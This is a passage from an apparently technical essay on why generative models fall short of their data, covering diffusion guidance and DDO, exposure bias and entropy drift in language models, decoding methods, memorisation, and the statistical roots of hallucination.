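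The popular weightings are also closer to maximum likelihood than they look. Kingma and Gao prove that if w never decreases as the noise increases, the loss is a likelihood bound for a modified dataset of images with varying amounts of noise added. The network receives the noise level as an input during training, and developers request a noise-free image when sampling. The clean images typically carry very little weight in this bound. Several widely used losses meet the condition, but the one with weights 2/(r + 1/r) does not, because its weight falls again when the noise is much stronger than the image.

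To test whether the condition matters in practice, Kingma and Gao replaced that weighting with five S-shaped ones that satisfy it, keeping the same network and sampler. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the earlier weighting had an FID of 1.85. The five replacements scored between 1.68 and 1.94, and four of them improved on it. The experiment did not include the uniform weights of the original likelihood bound. The results show that training with a good weighting can be a form of maximum likelihood, but on a noisier dataset than the one users want to imitate.

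### Where the bad samples come from

Even with good weights, many diffusion models produce some broken or incoherent images. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) attributes these images to limited network capacity combined with the training loss. Because the loss heavily penalizes omissions, a network too small to fit everything still spreads some probability over rare kinds of image and the regions around them. It has few examples there, so it learns those regions badly and produces strange images from them.

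Sampling can make this worse. The network trains only on real images with noise added, but each sampling step starts from the output of the step before. If an early step produces something unlike any noisy real image, the network has to continue from a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

Karras and colleagues illustrate their account with a two-dimensional example. The data form two classes, each a thin, branching tree built from 1,016 small Gaussians. They know the exact density, so they can train a small network on the exact answers at as many random points as they like. They also use many more sampling steps than the problem needs. The network still produces many points well outside the branches, and neither a shortage of data nor crude sampling can explain this.

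The example supports the part of the explanation about capacity. It doesn't test whether rare images suffer from a shortage of training examples, because there is no shortage here. It also doesn't compare different losses on the same network, so it can't separate the effect of the forward divergence from that of a small network.

Karras and colleagues also acknowledge that diffusion training is not quite maximum likelihood. The network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. Fitting the score is closely related to maximum likelihood and gives the same answer for a Gaussian model, but in general the two can differ. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching*, prove that matching the score is not enough to maximise the likelihood of a deterministic sampler that uses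 the learned score to generate images, and that a guarantee also requires controlling errors in higher derivatives. The argument about what maximum likelihood leaves out therefore applies to diffusion models by analogy, supported by similar behaviour rather than a general theorem.

### How guidance changes the samples

Guidance uses two denoisers, D₁ and D₀, where D₁ is the better one for the task. At each sampling step, both predict the clean image, and the sampler uses

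D_w = wD₁ + (1 − w)D₀

The result equals D₁ when w = 1 and moves past D₁, away from D₀, when w is above 1. For example, if D₁ predicts a brightness of 0.6 for a pixel and D₀ predicts 0.5, then w = 2 gives 0.7.

The standard version is classifier-free guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced it to replace a method that needed a separately trained classifier. Only D₁ receives the class or caption of the desired image. One network can serve as both D₁ and D₀ if developers hide the class or caption from it in a random share of the training examples. In the paper's tests, shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% was worse. The main drawback is that each sampling step needs two predictions instead of one.

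In terms of densities, if q₁ and q₀ are the distributions that the two denoisers represent at some noise level, the extrapolated prediction corresponds to a density proportional to

q₀(x) × [q₁(x)/q₀(x)]^w

This raises the probability of images to which the better model assigns a higher probability than the worse one does. For example, suppose the data follow N(0, 1), the better model has learned the slightly wide N(0, 1.2), and the worse model has learned N(0, 1.5). The formula gives a Gaussian with inverse variance w/1.2 − (w − 1)/1.5. For w = 2 this equals 1, so combining the two models recovers the data distribution even though both are too wide.

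The samples do not quite follow this density, because the guided density at each noise level is not the final density with the right amount of noise added. In the example, adding noise of variance 1 to N(0, 1) gives a variance of 2, but the guided density at that noise level has variance 1.96. Such small discrepancies accumulate during sampling. If a deterministic sampler starts from very strong noise, its samples have variance 1.2 × (1.2/1.5)^(w − 1), which is 0.96 instead of 1 for w = 2, and 0.61 instead of 0.75 for w = 4. Guidance therefore narrows the distribution more than its formula implies, and the difference grows with w. In real images, Karras and colleagues associate this distortion with oversaturated colours and missing kinds of image.

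### Guiding a model with a worse version of itself

One natural explanation for why classifier-free guidance works is that it makes images fit their class or caption better, which a later section covers. Karras and colleagues argue that it also pulls samples back towards the data, because it moves them away from a worse model whose density is more spread out. The worse model is a denoiser without labels. It has a harder task, because it must cover every class at once, and it usually gets only a small part of the training. One of their ImageNet models has an FID of 2.56 with class labels, and a version trained without them has 11.67.

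If this is right, a worse model with the same labels should do at least as well. The paper's method, autoguidance, uses a smaller, less trained version of the main model as D₀. In the two-dimensional example, classifier-free guidance removed the outliers but left whole branches of the tree empty. Lengthening the score vectors, which is similar to lowering the temperature of a language model, also emptied the outer branches. Autoguidance removed the outliers and kept all the branches.

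The table gives the results on ImageNet, at 512 by 512 and 64 by 64 pixels.

| FID | ImageNet-512, small model | ImageNet-512, largest model | ImageNet-64, small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 | 1.58 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.01 |

With autoguidance, the small model scores better than the largest model without it. For the small 512-pixel model, the guiding model D₀ was a smaller network with one sixteenth of the training. Most of the benefit came from the shorter training, since a less trained D₀ of the same size as the main model gave an FID of 1.51, while a smaller, fully trained D₀ gave 2.13. Autoguidance also works without labels, where classifier-free guidance is impossible, and lowered the unlabelled model's FID from 11.67 to 3.86.

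Karras and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in a further experiment. They randomly switched off 5% of the internal signals in a model with an FID of 2.56, which raised the FID to 4.98. A second copy with 10% switched off scored 15.00. Guiding the first copy with the second brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance also worked when they damaged both copies by adding noise to their inputs instead. But it did not help at all when the two copies had different kinds of damage. So the worse model has to make the same kind of errors as the better one, only larger, for extrapolation to cancel much of the error.

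Karras and colleagues tuned the settings for the lowest FID, using roughly 30,000 evaluations across all configurations, and each figure in the table is the best of three evaluations. They also searched for the best settings for the unguided models and classifier-free guidance, although those have fewer settings to adjust. For the small 512-pixel model, FD-DINOv2, a similar distance based on features from a different network, fell from 68.64 to 36.67. But they tuned the settings for that measure separately, so it isn't an independent check on the settings that gave the best FID. Choosing the best results probably lowers the reported FIDs, but it is unlikely to account for a drop of almost half.

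### Direct Discriminative Optimization

Guidance leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output at every sampling step. If the fault lies in the model's fit to the data, correcting the model itself should also work. Zheng and colleagues do this with Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO), which uses a loss adapted from generative adversarial networks but needs no second network to tell real images from generated ones.

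DDO starts with two copies of a trained model. One copy, the reference q_ref, stays fixed and generates a set of images. The other, q, continues to train on those images together with the real ones. The two copies jointly define a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image x is real:

d(x) = q(x)/(q(x) + q_ref(x))

Training raises the discriminator's output d on real images and lowers it on generated ones. The best possible discriminator between real images and images from the reference model is p(x)/(p(x) + q_ref(x)), so with unlimited capacity the optimum is q = p, the same as for maximum likelihood. The two methods differ when the model is imperfect. Likelihood training lowers the probability of bad images only indirectly, by raising the probability of real ones, whereas DDO also directly lowers the probability of images that the model generates too often.

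Two changes make this practical. Computing the likelihood of an image under a diffusion model takes many passes through the network, so Zheng and colleagues replace the difference in log-likelihood with the difference in denoising error at one random noise level. Log-likelihoods can run into the thousands, which would push d to almost exactly 0 or 1 and leave nothing to learn from, so they multiply the difference by a small number β, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. They also weight the generated images by a second number.

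The scaling changes the optimum. For a suitable second number, it is now proportional to

q_ref(x) × [p(x)/q_ref(x)]^(1/β)

This is the guidance formula again, with the data as the better model, the reference as the worse one and w = 1/β. For β = 0.05, w would be 20, which would push the model far beyond the data distribution. So Zheng and colleagues train only briefly, choose the checkpoint with the best FID, make it the new reference and start another round.

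Without guidance, the FID fell from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 with class labels, from 1.58 to 0.97 on ImageNet-64 and from 1.96 to 1.26 on ImageNet-512. Zheng and colleagues measured 1.85 and 1.60 for the first two starting models, so the improvements on their own measurements are slightly larger. The best results took 16, 24 and 28 rounds of further training. On ImageNet-512, one round uses only 0.34% as many training images as the original training, but they also tried different settings on about 20 machines in each round. If all those runs went to full length, together they used nearly twice as many images as the original training. Much of the gain came early, with the FID on ImageNet-64 reaching 1.31 after three rounds.

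The most useful comparison is between DDO and more of the original training. Training the CIFAR-10 model with the ordinary diffusion loss for as long as one further round of DDO did not improve the FID, and made it worse if the optimiser was reset. The network and the real images were the same in both cases, so DDO's improvement must come from the new loss and the model's own samples. One short run doesn't rule out that longer ordinary training or a larger network would help, and larger models in the same family do have lower FIDs before any correction.

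Diffusion models are not the only image generators that produce poor samples without guidance. Zheng and colleagues also applied DDO to VAR, a family of autoregressive image models. These models compute an exact likelihood for the codes that represent an image, so they are trained by maximising likelihood directly rather than by fitting a score. Without guidance or other sampling tricks, DDO reduced the FID of the smaller of two VAR models from 11.33 to 3.12, and that of the larger from 4.74 to 1.79.

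Together, these results are strong evidence that much of the missing quality was lost because the models fit their training data imperfectly. A model that reproduced the data distribution exactly would already have the lowest possible FID, apart from sampling error, so no correction could improve it. The corrections did lower the real models' FID, without new photographs. Adding autoguidance after DDO lowered FID on ImageNet-512 only slightly further, from 1.26 to 1.21, as one would expect if both methods correct largely the same errors.

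### Stronger guidance than the data call for

The argument is weaker for guidance as people actually use it. Ho and Salimans measured FID on ImageNet-64 over a wide range of guidance strengths. The table gives some of their results, with w converted to the formula above. The Inception score is higher when a classifier can label the images confidently and the labels vary across the set.

| Guidance w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
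|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (none) | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 |
| 2.0 | 12.60 | 170.1 |
| 5.0 | 26.22 | 260.2 |

A little guidance brings the samples closer to the data. More guidance moves them further away but makes each image easier to recognise. The best strength depends on the measure. Karras and colleagues tested classifier-free guidance on their small 512-pixel model and found the lowest FID at a guidance strength of w = 1.4 and the lowest FD-DINOv2 at w = 1.9. They note that high values are common in practice, even though they saturate the colours and reduce variety.

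An imperfect fit cannot fully explain this preference. Someone who chooses w = 5 for its clear, typical pictures wants a higher proportion of such pictures than the training data contains. Even a perfect copy of the data's distribution would not provide that, so a low FID is the wrong target. Unusual images become rarer as a result, and Ho and Salimans warn that this loss of variety may do harm in deployed systems, where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

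## What goes wrong when text is generated token by token

An image generator can go wrong when an early sampling step produces something unlike any training input, because every later step depends on it. Language models have the same weakness, and a single reply can take thousands of steps.

During training, a language model predicts each token from the real text before it, a method called teacher forcing. If a training text reads "The ferry leaves at noon from the north pier", the model might give "nine" a higher probability than "noon" after "leaves at". The loss penalizes the low probability of "noon", but the model still predicts the next token from "The ferry leaves at noon". When the model generates its own text, it predicts each token from the ones it has already generated, so if it samples "nine", it continues from "The ferry leaves at nine" without correction.

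The training loss is an average over the beginnings of real texts, so it doesn't measure what the model does after a beginning that no person would write. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. According to Huszár, the autoregressive models of 2015 typically had trouble recovering from an unlikely beginning and went on to produce a seemingly random string of symbols.

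Teacher forcing is ordinary maximum likelihood for an autoregressive model. A perfect model would have no exposure bias, because the prefixes it generated would follow the same distribution as real ones. When the fit is imperfect, the question is how fast a small error grows with the length of the text.

### The compounding argument

A well-known argument against generating text token by token is that small error rates compound. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of being free of errors. At 10,000 tokens the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that compounding errors are a fundamental limitation.

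Errors of this size add only 0.001 nats per token to the loss, by the earlier formula for implausible outputs, −log(1 − ε). That is 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and e^(−1) is again 37%.

The argument assumes that errors are independent, but they may cluster in difficult texts. If one text in ten has an error rate of 1% per token and the others have none, the average rate is still 0.1%, yet 90% of the texts contain no error.

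It also treats a text as ruined from the first error onwards. If a model never recovers, about 37% of the tokens in a set of 1,000-token texts are errors or come after one. If a model has a 5% chance of recovering at each token, recovery takes 20 tokens on average, and only about 2% of tokens are errors or come before the model has recovered from one. A reader would judge the two models very differently, although the same share of their texts contains an error.

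Some evidence suggests that the pessimistic assumptions are wrong. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) note in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that reasoning models and instruction-tuned models can produce long, coherent outputs. If errors were independent and irrecoverable, these models would need an extremely low error rate to do this. But they have had further training, so their success is weak evidence of what maximum likelihood training can do alone.

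Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, tested the effect of length more directly. They trained networks to imitate an expert controller in a walking simulation and in an Atari game, using a log loss on each action, and varied the length of the task. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. Performance was also largely independent of length in simplified experiments on text generation, though those results were less clear-cut. So errors do not always compound as the task gets longer, but these experts were themselves trained networks, which are probably easier for another network to imitate than human writers are.

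### Entropy that rises with length

Errors in open-ended text are hard to count because a surprising word may be a good one. An alternative is to compare the model's average negative log-probability per token on human text (its cross-entropy) with the same average on text it generates (its entropy). The two are equal if the model matches the data distribution perfectly.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares four language models' cross-entropy on human text with the entropy of their own long generations. The entropy of the generations was higher for all four. Expressed as perplexity, the increase for GPT-2 was from 23.7 on human text to 61.2 on its generations. The smallest increase, for another transformer, was from 28.1 to 34.7.

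They also proved a limit on the difference. If a model has an average divergence of ε nats per token, texts have T tokens and the vocabulary has M, then

|cross-entropy − entropy| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

where both quantities are per token. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the function −log q of a whole text. This function has no upper limit if q can be arbitrarily small, so they first mix the model with a share ε of uniformly random text. The mixing costs about ε nats per text and keeps the function below T log M + log(1/ε). Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, restate the bound for whole texts, which multiplies both sides by T.

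With a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is 48 nats per token. Entropy over 50,000 tokens can't exceed 10.8 nats, so the bound doesn't limit the drift. Guaranteeing a drift of less than 0.1 nats would require a divergence of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token.

A better proof would not remove the problem, as an example from Braverman and colleagues shows. Their model starts out writing perfectly, but at each token it has a probability of 1/T of switching permanently to random words. This is the compounding argument in the case where the model cannot recover from an error. When T = 1,000, the model's loss on human text is only 0.001 nats per token above the optimum. If real text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, the entropy of the model's output starts at 3 nats and rises to about 7.9 nats by the thousandth token, when 63% of its texts have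 switched to random words.

Cao and colleagues measured the drift in 19 more recent models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly as human text went on, but the entropy per token rose as the models' own text went on.

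Larger models had much the same problem with prose. Across the two kinds of prose, the gap between entropy and loss scaled with roughly the −0.05 power of model size, so a model ten times larger had a gap only about 11% smaller. On code, the exponent was around −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size roughly halved the gap. The newer model families did somewhat better on prose, with an exponent of about −0.13.

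Cao and colleagues offer a simple model of why prose improves so slowly. Suppose a program memorises m training tokens and derails whenever it generates a token that occurred only once among them. If the frequency of a token is proportional to 1/rank^α, the chance of generating such a token falls in proportion to

m^(1/α − 1)

For the code dataset, α was about 1.5, so ten times as much data would cut the chance by 54%. For the stories, α was about 1.1, and the cut would be only 21%, because a larger collection of stories also contains more words and ideas that occur just once. The predictions are close to the measured exponents, but, as Cao and colleagues say, three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

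If models recovered from mistakes after about 20 tokens, the gap should level off within the first hundred or so. Instead, it kept growing with length, which suggests that models sampled exactly as trained do not fully recover. But entropy is only an indirect measure of mistakes, since a story with more unexpected turns has higher entropy even if it contains none.

### Why the most probable text is no remedy

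If improbable tokens cause the trouble, one response is to choose probable ones. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends several promising partial texts at once and returns the one with the highest total probability.

Both methods can produce very bad text. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues drew attention to language models that fell into dull repetition when a decoder sought high probability. Ahmed and Singh, summarising this work and later studies, report that human ratings rise with a text's probability up to a point and then fall. One would expect this if good text is typical of the data rather than maximally probable.

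Even a model that fits the data perfectly can produce endless repetition. Suppose that after a phrase has appeared several times in a row, as in a chorus or a chant, real texts repeat it once more 60% of the time. Sampling normally from a model that matched these probabilities exactly would add 1.5 further repetitions on average, but greedy decoding would repeat the phrase forever.

Around the same time, Stahlberg and Byrne searched a translation model exhaustively for its most probable output and found that this was often the empty translation. For example, if a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If the model also gives a 2% chance to stopping immediately, the empty output is more probable than this or any similarly probable translation. With ordinary sampling, this small error would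 produce an empty output about once in 50 attempts, but exact search would return one every time.

Most current systems avoid both problems by sampling, but they change the probabilities first. Lowering the temperature to τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. The table applies three of these rules to the earlier sentence about the capital of Australia.

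| Continuation | Unchanged | Temperature 0.8 | Top-p 0.8 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Melbourne | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation removes rare errors, which are the ones that derail a long text. It doesn't remove common errors, and in this example top-p sampling makes Sydney slightly more frequent.

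Truncation also makes many good texts impossible to generate. Suppose a rule discards 2% of the probability at each step, and the model is accurate enough that 2% of the tokens in human text are among those discarded. The chance that a human text of 1,000 tokens contains none of them is 0.98^1000, or less than two in a billion. The truncated model would then give zero probability to almost every human text of that length, so its forward divergence would be infinite.

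Cao and colleagues measured the same trade-off. Temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy and raised the loss on human text. Entropy matched the loss at about the same temperature in small and large models, which may explain why developers still truncate the output of large models about as heavily as that of small ones. Instruction tuning also reduced entropy and raised the loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Users who see only tuned, truncated output therefore don't see the upward drift that is still present in the base model.

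According to Ahmed and Singh (2026), repetition is also still a problem, and diverse, coherent text remains hard to generate. It is harder to tell whether models still produce empty outputs, because chat systems don't search exhaustively for the most probable reply, so their users would rarely see this failure even if it persists.

### Correcting entropy without losing variety

In principle, it is possible to remove the drift without paying for it in likelihood. Braverman and colleagues adjust the probability of whole texts:

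q_α(x) ∝ q(x)^(1 + α)

They choose the α that gives the lowest cross-entropy on human text. At that value the derivative with respect to α is zero, so log q has the same average under the adjusted model as under the data. The adjusted model's entropy then equals its cross-entropy. Its cross-entropy can't be higher than the original model's, because α = 0 gives the original model.

The rescaling is difficult because it requires a sum over every possible text. Ordinary temperature rescales each token separately, which is easy to compute but has no such guarantee. Practical versions look a short way ahead. Ahmed and Singh multiply the probability of each candidate token by e^(−αH), where H is the expected entropy of the next few tokens if the model chooses that candidate. A token that leads towards gibberish has a high H, so it becomes less likely.

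They report better results than top-k, top-p and min-p sampling on creative writing, summarisation and mathematical reasoning. Another language model judged the writing, and its ratings are weaker evidence than human ratings. The formula also works in only one direction, because repetition has low entropy and a positive α makes tokens that lead to repetition more likely. Cao and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version would calibrate entropy without raising the loss if other models can accurately predict future entropy. They call this version impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

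### Training on the model's own text

Another approach is to make training more like actual use. Scheduled sampling, which contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition, keeps each real token in the input with probability ε and otherwise replaces it with one drawn from the model. The target for the next prediction is still the token from the original text. During training, ε falls from 1 to 0.

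Huszár used texts of only two symbols to prove that this objective has the wrong optimum, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose half the texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". If the program replaces "New" with a draw from the model, the model may receive "Los" while the target remains "York". Whenever a replacement occurs, the target is unrelated to the word the model receives, so the model learns the overall frequencies of second words, half "York" and half "Angeles".

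With ε = ½, the best prediction after "New" is therefore

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

for "York", leaving a quarter for "Angeles". A quarter of the ideal model's texts are "New Angeles" or "Los York", which never occur in the data. At ε = 0, the proportion rises to half. Ordinary maximum likelihood would get every text right.

In longer texts, the optimum at ε = 0 predicts each token from its position alone. Such a model would recover easily from mistakes, as Huszár remarks, but only because its predictions don't depend on earlier tokens. He suspects that scheduled sampling did well in the competition because training stopped long before it reached this optimum.

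After the model has written "Los", training lacks a correct target, which is what a person would write next. DAgger, a method from robotics that Foster and colleagues discuss, gets such targets by asking an expert for the right action in every situation the learner reaches. Asking human writers to continue billions of faulty beginnings would be far too expensive, but a larger language model can serve as the expert when developers train a smaller one.

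Unlikelihood training penalizes repetition directly. It adds −log(1 − q(c)) to the usual loss for each unwanted token c, such as a word that has already appeared in the text and is not the correct next token. This penalty is 0.69 nats if the model gives c a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 nats at 0.9.

This also shifts the optimum away from the data distribution. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the one that repeats an earlier word is correct 30% of the time. With equal weight on the two losses, the best model gives that token a probability of 18%. The shift is deliberate, because developers want less repetition than greedy decoding would produce. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, argues that random sampling is the better choice if it works equally well, because it requires no further training.

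### What theory says about length

Whether a different training loss could prevent errors from compounding depends on whether the model family contains the data distribution. The relevant theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Next-token prediction is the special case where the expert is a writer and each action is a token.

Older analyses gave reason for pessimism. If every step earns up to one point and an early mistake can spoil all later steps, the expected loss can grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues show that the log loss can do much better. They measure the difference between distributions over whole texts with the squared Hellinger distance,

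D² = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

Suppose developers choose among K candidate models by maximum likelihood on n texts, and one candidate is exactly right. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(K/δ)/n

For any quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average is at most D below the writers' average. This bound does not depend on the length of the texts. With a million candidates, a million texts and δ = 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.006.

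This is consistent with divergence adding up over tokens, as a coin with an unknown bias shows. An estimate of the bias from n recordings of T tosses each uses nT tosses, so its expected divergence per toss is about 1/(2nT). Over a new sequence of T tosses, this adds up to about 1/(2n). Longer sequences offer more opportunities for error but also provide more data, and the two effects cancel.

They cancel only because the same bias applies to every toss. If each position had its own bias, each estimate would use only n tosses, and the total divergence would grow with T. Transformers meet this condition because they use the same parameters at every position. The size of the family is a bigger problem. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that log K is about 11 billion, and the bound is not useful with fewer than roughly 20 billion texts.

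Foster and colleagues also discuss recoverability, the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Mistakes in text are often easy to recover from, since a good writer can correct a false sentence in the next one. But recoverability measures how well an expert could recover, and a model may not have learned to do the same.

The guarantee breaks down when no candidate is exactly right. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the squared distance can then exceed that of the best available candidate by a factor that grows in proportion to length. The preference of the forward divergence for covering everything explains why. Suppose developers have to choose between two models:

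- Model A is perfect on 99.9% of texts, but it gives the remaining 0.1%, perhaps texts in a rare dialect, a log-probability that is too low by 5 nats per token.
- Model B covers every kind of text but has a 0.1% chance of a wrong token at each step.

For texts of 1,000 tokens, A's average loss is 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 nats and B's is 1 nat, so maximum likelihood selects B. Yet 63% of B's texts contain an error, while A's distribution can be within 0.1% of the data. At 100 tokens, the losses are 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which still favor B, but only about 10% of B's texts contain an error. Choosing B therefore does more harm as texts get longer.

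The data contain enough information to choose better. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a method called the ρ-estimator, which compares models in pairs and limits how much any one text can count. If r is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a text, the text contributes

(√(1/r) − 1)/(√(1/r) + 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1, with negative values favouring the model in the numerator. In the example with 1,000 tokens, 99.9% of texts contribute −0.24 in favour of A, and the rest contribute almost 1 against it. A wins easily. With this method, the error stays within a constant factor of the best candidate's at any length. But it requires a search for the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks.

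Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each token must, in some cases, multiply the error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the text's length. They also show that, for a simple family of autoregressive models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, more computation can divide this factor by any fixed constant.

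The result about separate losses relies on a special construction in which the best candidate's error is only 2^(−T) and the positions share no parameters, so it doesn't prove that a transformer must deteriorate at this rate. The entropy drift in real models could arise because the model family cannot represent human text exactly. It could also arise, as Cao and colleagues explain it, because the data contain too few examples of rare things, even though the family is adequate. More parameters would help in the first case and more data in the second, though for prose more data would help very slowly.

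## Why models fitted to finite data copy or invent

Training sets are always finite, and an unrestricted model fits one best by reproducing its examples, which is why more data helps. Copying is a problem because users usually want something new and some of the examples may contain private details. But some of the new texts a model writes will be false.

### Why the training loss favours copying

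Suppose a corpus has a billion different texts of 1,000 tokens each. A model that recites one of them at random gives each a probability of one in a billion, so its training loss is log 10⁹, or 20.7 nats per text. If real text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, a model that matches the data distribution exactly has a loss of about 3,000 nats per text. The reciting model therefore has a far lower training loss, and its flaw appears only on texts outside the corpus, where its loss is infinite.

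A network too small to store the whole corpus has to leave most of it out, and the size of each gain in likelihood affects what it keeps. A ten-digit telephone number adds 23 nats to the loss if the model has to guess every digit, and memorising the number removes nearly all of them. In the earlier recipe example, learning to use only the listed ingredients could reduce the loss by as little as 0.05 nats per recipe. If the telephone number appears once, the recipe rule brings the larger total gain when the corpus has more than about 450 recipes. If 100 copies of a web page contain the number, memorising it reduces the total loss by about 2,300 nats, and the rule needs about 45,000 recipes to match that gain.

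Some memorisation is useful. Large language models rarely make mistakes about facts that many texts mention, such as Einstein's birthday, and a user who asks for that date wants the memorised answer. But the loss does not distinguish such facts from private information, such as a telephone number that its owner does not want the model to recite.

### Why diffusion models generalise before they memorise

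Diffusion training has the same optimum. Given a noisy image y, the prediction that minimises the loss on a finite training set is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖y − αxᵢ‖²/(2σ²))

where α and σ are the strengths of image and noise, as before. Take greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, and suppose two training images differ by 20% of the brightness range in a typical pixel. If y is the first image with 10% noise and α close to 1, the second image's weight is smaller by a factor of about e^2048. The last sampling steps therefore lead to a single training image. According to Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, this optimum always copies unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Yet models trained on far fewer images produce new ones.

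To find out why, they trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale portraits. They counted a generated portrait as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. In a network with 4 million parameters, image quality, as measured by FID, peaked after about 100,000 training steps, however many portraits the training set contained. Copies appeared only after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 portraits and 3 million for 10,000. By the same estimate, a model trained on fewer than about 330 portraits starts to copy before its image quality peaks.

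Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether copying starts later with more training images because the network sees each one less often. They used the entire training set at every step, so after a given number of steps every model had seen each of its images the same number of times. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. The optimum for a finite training set has a smooth part, close to the right answer for the whole data distribution, and a jagged part that depends on the particular images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. The researchers derived the speed of learning in a simplified network, with a frozen, random first layer, from the eigenvalues of a matrix. When this network has many more parameters than training images,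 the eigenvalues fall into well-separated groups, one for generalising and one for memorising.

Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before copying began. With enough training images, the network can no longer represent the jagged part and does not copy, however long it trains. With fewer images, developers have to stop training before copying begins, and they can't use the training loss to choose when, because it keeps falling as the copying starts.

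The experiments used networks of only 1 to 16 million parameters, trained with a simpler optimiser than most diffusion models use. On synthetic data, the usual optimiser produced the same two stages in far fewer steps. Bonnaire and colleagues also cite studies in which two large commercial systems, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, reproduced a non-negligible part of their training data.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

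A language model that doesn't recite its training text may invent an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a 600-billion-parameter model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given output is valid. They divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and they assume that the training data contain no errors. Half of the test items are valid outputs drawn from p, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. Any generator can take this test if we accept an output x whenever q(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv ("is it valid") be the share of items that this classifier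 gets wrong, and err the probability that the model generates an error. Then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of false ones. For birthdays it is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ = |q(A) − p(A)|, measures miscalibration. A is the set of outputs that the classifier accepts, so δ is the difference between how often the model generates accepted outputs and how often they occur in the data.

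The proof relates the classifier's mistakes to the generator's error rate, err. Each error that the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. The model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err. The classifier's other mistakes are valid outputs that it rejects. If B is the set of all rejected outputs, these mistakes add p(B)/2 to err_iiv. The model generates outputs from B with probability at least p(B) − δ. Valid outputs in B account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors in B therefore have a total probability of at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the contributions from both kinds of mistake gives the bound.

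For example, suppose a corpus consists of statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally frequent in the data distribution, but the training set covers only 800 of them. The table compares three models that have memorised those 800 dates. Each model gives a different amount of probability to statements about the other 200 people, and spreads it evenly over all 365 dates.

| | Calibrated | Half as many guesses | No guesses |
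|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming an unseen person | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Miscalibration δ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
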